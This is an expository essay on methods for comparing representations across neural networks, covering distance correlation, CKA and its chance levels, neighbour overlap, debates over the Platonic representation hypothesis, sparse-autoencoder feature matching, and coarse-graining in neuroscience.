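An experiment can show that a network uses a particular direction or region, but researchers can't use its coordinates to find the same representation in a second network. Networks with the same architecture may order their units differently, and networks of different widths have no common axes. Most methods therefore compare the relative positions of points. Independently trained networks often place the same inputs close together, but the exact distances are less similar, and single directions are even harder to match.

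### Comparing lists of distances

Second-order comparison starts with a set of inputs that both networks can process. The researcher calculates the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs in the first network, does the same in the second, and correlates the two lists of distances. The networks can have different widths, because the distance between two vectors is a single number in any space.

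For example, suppose three networks process the same four photographs, two of cats and two of trucks. Network A has two hidden units and produces (1, 4) and (2, 4) for the cats and (5, 1) and (6, 1) for the trucks. Network B has three hidden units and produces (0, 6, 2), (2, 6, 1), (8, 0, 2) and (9, 0, 4) for the same photographs in the same order. Network C produces the same activations as A, except that those for the two cats are swapped.

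| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 and cat 2 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| Cat 1 and truck 1 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 4.24 |
| Cat 1 and truck 2 | 5.83 | 11.00 | 5.00 |
| Cat 2 and truck 1 | 4.24 | 8.54 | 5.00 |
| Cat 2 and truck 2 | 5.00 | 9.70 | 5.83 |
| Truck 1 and truck 2 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 1.00 |

If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the distances for pair *i* in two networks, and *ā* and *b̄* are their averages, the correlation is

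$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

The distances in A and B have a correlation of 0.999, even though B has an extra unit and its distances are about twice as large. The distances in A and C have a correlation of 0.94, but the four distances between a cat and a truck have a correlation of 0. The overall correlation is high only because both networks place cats near cats and trucks near trucks.

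### Colours and faces

Laakso and Cottrell used this method in 2000 to answer Fodor and Lepore, who had argued that networks with different numbers of units can't share contents. As Townsend describes the experiments, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort reflectance spectra into five colours. Networks with three to ten hidden units had correlations of about 0.9 with one another. So did networks with five hidden units that started from different random weights. The correlation between the hidden layers and the input spectra was only about 0.3, so the networks had not simply copied the arrangement of their inputs. Townsend repeated the experiments and got similar results.

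This answers the claim that networks of different widths can't be compared. But it doesn't show that matching points have the same content, and it requires both networks to process the same inputs, which Calvo Garzón thought unrealistic. Townsend suggests comparing the average vector for each category instead. Two networks trained on different photographs of the same people could then have comparable arrangements.

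He tried three versions of the comparison on face recognition, using two collections of photographs, one of ten people and one of fifteen. For each collection, he trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 networks with 5 to 25. The networks correctly classified 91–99% of the photographs withheld from training. He also trained 660 networks, with up to 25 hidden units each, to sort spectra by hue, lightness or saturation. The table gives the average correlations between pairs of networks trained on the same task.

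| Networks | All points | Category averages | Points within a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 80 units | 0.88–0.94 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.66–0.87 |
| Faces, 5–25 units | 0.74–0.83 | 0.07 | Below 0.25 |
| Colours, up to 25 units | 0.78–0.96 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.48–0.81 |

The small face networks are like networks A and C. They all separated the people, which was enough to produce a fairly high correlation over all points, but they arranged the people relative to one another in almost entirely different ways. If the content of "person 3" depends on its position among the other people, as Churchland held, these networks classified faces accurately using representations with almost entirely different contents. On Shea's view, they could still share a vehicle for each person.

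The colour networks agreed well even though they were as narrow as the small face networks, so a consistent arrangement does not require a wide hidden layer. The face networks with 80 units also differed from the small ones in more than size, because they all had the same width while the small ones varied. A likelier explanation for the difference between the tasks is that colours have an order. Orange lies between red and yellow, and a network that has to separate them will tend to preserve that order. The ten people have no such order, and the training targets treated every pair of them as equally different.

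The spectra don't fully explain the agreement between colour networks. When Townsend averaged the raw spectra for each of ten hues, the arrangement of these averages had a correlation of 0.81 with the arrangement in the hidden layers. If each network had kept that much of the original arrangement and added its own independent noise, two networks would have a correlation of about 0.81², or 0.66. The actual correlation was 0.97, so training added something that the networks had in common. The task also mattered, since networks that sorted the same spectra by different properties had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.57.

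### What a matching arrangement leaves open

Laakso and Cottrell's method compares two whole arrangements of points, and the researcher has to specify which points correspond. In these experiments, two points correspond if the same input produced them. Churchland thought that the shapes alone would usually be enough to match the points, since there would generally be only one way to fit one arrangement onto the other.

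Matching representations by their arrangement fails when the arrangement is very regular. Under neural collapse, an image classifier's class averages are all the same distance from one another. A classifier for ten breeds of dog and a classifier for ten kinds of truck would then have the same arrangement, and any breed could be paired with any truck and still give a perfect score, even though the paired representations are of different things.

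### Similarity analysis and CKA

Neuroscientists use the same kind of calculation under the name representational similarity analysis. They make a table of how different the responses to each pair of stimuli are, then compare the tables for two systems. In machine learning, a common alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The researcher subtracts the average vector in each network and calculates the dot product between every pair of vectors, including each vector with itself. If *K* and *L* are the resulting tables for the two networks, then

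$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) works out what such measures do not capture and what values they take when one network's inputs are shuffled, so that only chance agreement remains. The last row concerns neighbour overlap, the share of each input's *k* nearest neighbours that two networks have in common.

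| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Average score for *n* shuffled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances | Rotation; multiplying all distances by one factor; adding a constant to all of them | 0 |
| CKA | Rotation; multiplying all distances by one factor | Rises with the number of dimensions in use |
| Neighbour overlap | Any change that keeps the order of the distances from each input | *k*/(*n* − 1) |

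All of these measures can change when each unit is rescaled separately, even though the weights of a ReLU network can be adjusted to keep its output the same. In the earlier example with vectors at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), multiplying the first unit's activation by 5 gives three new distances whose correlation with the old ones is −0.24.

The chance level of CKA is a practical problem. Shi and colleagues give it as

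$$\frac{\sqrt{P_KP_L}}{n-1},\qquad P=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

where the *λₖ* are the variances along a layer's principal components. *P* counts the directions that carry the variance: it is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally. Two unrelated layers with 4,096 independent and equally variable units would have a CKA of about 0.80 on 1,024 inputs, and about 0.04 on 100,000. Real layers spread their variance less evenly, so their chance level is lower, but a wider network can still look more similar to others simply because it is wider.

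A single shared outlier can also raise the score. Two unrelated layers of 100 units, compared on 1,000 inputs, have a CKA of about 0.09 by chance. If one input produces a vector 20 times as long as the others in both layers, CKA rises to about 0.9, because that input's dot product with itself dominates both tables of dot products. A token with massive activations could have this effect. Scaling all vectors to the same length before computing CKA would prevent it.

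### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, tasks and kinds of input converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their evidence came from comparing separately trained vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they measured the overlap between its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap tended to be higher for better language models. The trend was weaker when they measured similarity with CKA.

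In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined whether model size could explain these trends. Larger models are wider, which raises the chance level of CKA. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, so their highest chance score will tend to exceed that of two models with fewer layers.

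Their correction shuffles the captions, recalculates the highest score over all pairs of layers, and repeats this many times. If *t* is the level that only 5% of the scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-t}{1-t},\,0\right)$$

where *s* is the original score. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near which, and find little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry.

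Shi and colleagues think the correction may cause part of that contrast. The threshold *t* tends to depend on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, and a large one has a best score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5. Calibration turns these scores into 0.38 and 0.20, so the large model looks less similar. In one family of language models, calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues used the middle or last layer throughout, the trend kept its direction after calibration. The evidence for convergence in overall geometry is therefore weaker than it appeared from the original scores, but nobody has ruled out convergence.

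### Agreement about neighbours and about distances

CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways: it covers all pairs of inputs, and it depends on the size of the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences by comparing large-scale structure without using the size of the distances. You and colleagues built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two trees shared. This overlap also grew with model size, which they took as evidence of convergence beyond local neighbourhoods.

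But a spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared between vision and language models. The tree result therefore mostly repeats the neighbour result.

You and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how far away the shared neighbours are. After putting both models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared neighbour the weight

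$$\exp\left(-\frac{\left|\log d_A-\log d_B\right|}{\tau}\right)$$

where *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are its distances in the two models and a smaller *τ* is stricter. The calibrated overlap kept 86% of its value at *τ* = 1, 39% at *τ* = 0.1 and 6% at *τ* = 0.01. A 10% mismatch has a weight of 0.91 at the first setting and 0.39 at the second, so the typical mismatch was probably around 10%. That isn't large in itself. In a layer where distances concentrate, though, it could exceed the difference between an input's nearest neighbour and its hundredth-nearest.

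Differences in training could produce this pattern. Shi and colleagues analysed a simple model of two learners that have the same data but different training objectives. With enough data, a squared distance *D* in the first becomes

$$2\left(1-e^{-D/2t}\right)$$

in the second, where *t* is a training setting. At *t* = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. Every input keeps the same neighbours, but CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners receive. In a linear autoencoder, even two runs with the same objective can keep different distances because of their starting weights, unless weight decay removes the difference. These are results about small models, and several of the predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested trained networks that did not meet the theorems' conditions.

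### How fine the agreement is

An overlap score also depends on how many inputs the researcher compares. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 images as queries but searched for their neighbours in larger collections. The share of neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million.

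Their example of a car suggests why. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model, and both are good matches. When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection, whatever its size, the overlap stayed stable. Shi and colleagues point out that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection, so the fall in overlap is at least partly a change in what the test measures. The two readings are compatible, since the models' neighbours match in broad category but much less in which items are closest within it.

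Two models trained on the same kind of input agree better than two trained on different kinds. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found overlaps of about 0.5 between two vision models and between two language models on the Wikipedia data, compared with at most 0.143 between a vision model and a language model. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same kind persisted in larger collections.

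The results also depend on the captions. On photographs with long, detailed captions, Herbst and colleagues found overlaps above 0.3 between vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's overlap and its score on a test of general knowledge was 0.66 with these captions and 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. The overlap had no significant relation to the models' scores on mathematical problems.

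One of their results is a reason not to treat neighbour overlap as the final test of a shared representation. CLIP learns to place each image close to its own caption in a common space, yet its image and text vectors had less neighbour overlap than those of some vision and language models trained separately. A researcher could still find a picture's caption much more directly in CLIP, because its images and captions already share a space.

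### Matching single directions

A researcher should compare directions in two networks by the scores they give to a common set of inputs. Suppose a copy of the cat-and-truck network has its two units swapped. The direction from trucks to cats is (−0.8, 0.6) in the original and (0.6, −0.8) in the copy. Their cosine similarity is −0.96, as if they were nearly opposite, yet every photograph has the same score along both. Comparing scores would match one representation with another, which a correlation between whole arrangements cannot do.

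Sparse autoencoders allow an easier test, because researchers can train several on the same layer of the same network. The dictionaries then share one activation space, so researchers can compare their directions by cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose and the later study of massive activations both found that many features still differ between autoencoders with different random starting points. All of this disagreement comes from the autoencoders, since a second-order comparison of the layer with itself would score exactly 1.

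Some of the mismatch between dictionaries may be harmless. One of the ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku covered counts from 35 to 55, but another autoencoder might divide the same curve into ranges from 25 to 45 and from 45 to 65, and one with a larger dictionary might use twenty narrower features. Few of the directions would match, although each dictionary could reconstruct the curve accurately. The curve would then be a better candidate for a representation than any single feature, since the features would depend on how each dictionary divided it. Overlap figures alone don't show how often this happens. Until someone measures that, a feature that appears in only one dictionary is weak evidence of a distinct representation in the network.

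### Re-identification by coarse-graining

In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace considers the same difficulty in brains. Some philosophers hold that vehicles are real even if what they represent depends partly on the purposes of whoever explains the system. To support this, they need to show that researchers find the same vehicle at different times, in different animals and with different instruments. But connections between neurons vary from brain to brain and from moment to moment, so two patterns of activity are never the same in every respect, and someone has to decide which respects count.

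Mace argues that other ways of showing that a vehicle is real lead back to this problem. A better instrument would help only if researchers could check that it detects real vehicles, which they would do by comparing its results with those of other instruments. Manipulating a pattern and observing the effect on behaviour is not enough either, because current techniques affect too much of the brain at once to isolate the cause.

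In practice, neuroscientists ignore some of the variation by smoothing the timing of a neuron's signals, or by averaging over electrodes or a group of animals. Mace calls this coarse-graining and thinks it is good scientific practice, because it lets researchers generalise from one brain to another. But it may treat different vehicles as the same or discard a detail that the brain depends on. So finding the same coarse pattern twice doesn't prove that the brain uses it.

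The comparisons between artificial networks mostly fit this description. Neighbour overlap discards the distances, and it stays stable in large collections only when the neighbourhoods grow with the collection. Townsend's category averages discard the differences between photographs. His spectra also show how coarse-graining can create a likeness. The arrangement of the individual spectra had a correlation of 0.20 with the arrangement of the hidden vectors for ten hues. Averaging both by hue, using labels supplied by the researcher, raised the correlation to 0.81.

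Coarse-graining does not guarantee agreement, though. Averaging the small face networks' vectors for each person lowered the correlation from about 0.8 to 0.07. Shuffling the inputs is a further check, since any similarity that remains can't depend on what the inputs have in common. Mace's point about crude manipulation is also weaker for artificial networks, because a researcher can record every activation and set each one exactly.

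A researcher can therefore test more directly whether two networks share a representation by learning a map from one network's activation space to the other's, transferring a vector, and checking whether the second network uses it correctly. Koepke and colleagues mention an early result of this kind, in which Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a linear map. A flexible map could produce some of the correct results itself, so the test should include categories that the researcher left out when fitting the map. If the second network handled those correctly too, it would be hard to argue that the shared pattern existed only in the researcher's averages.
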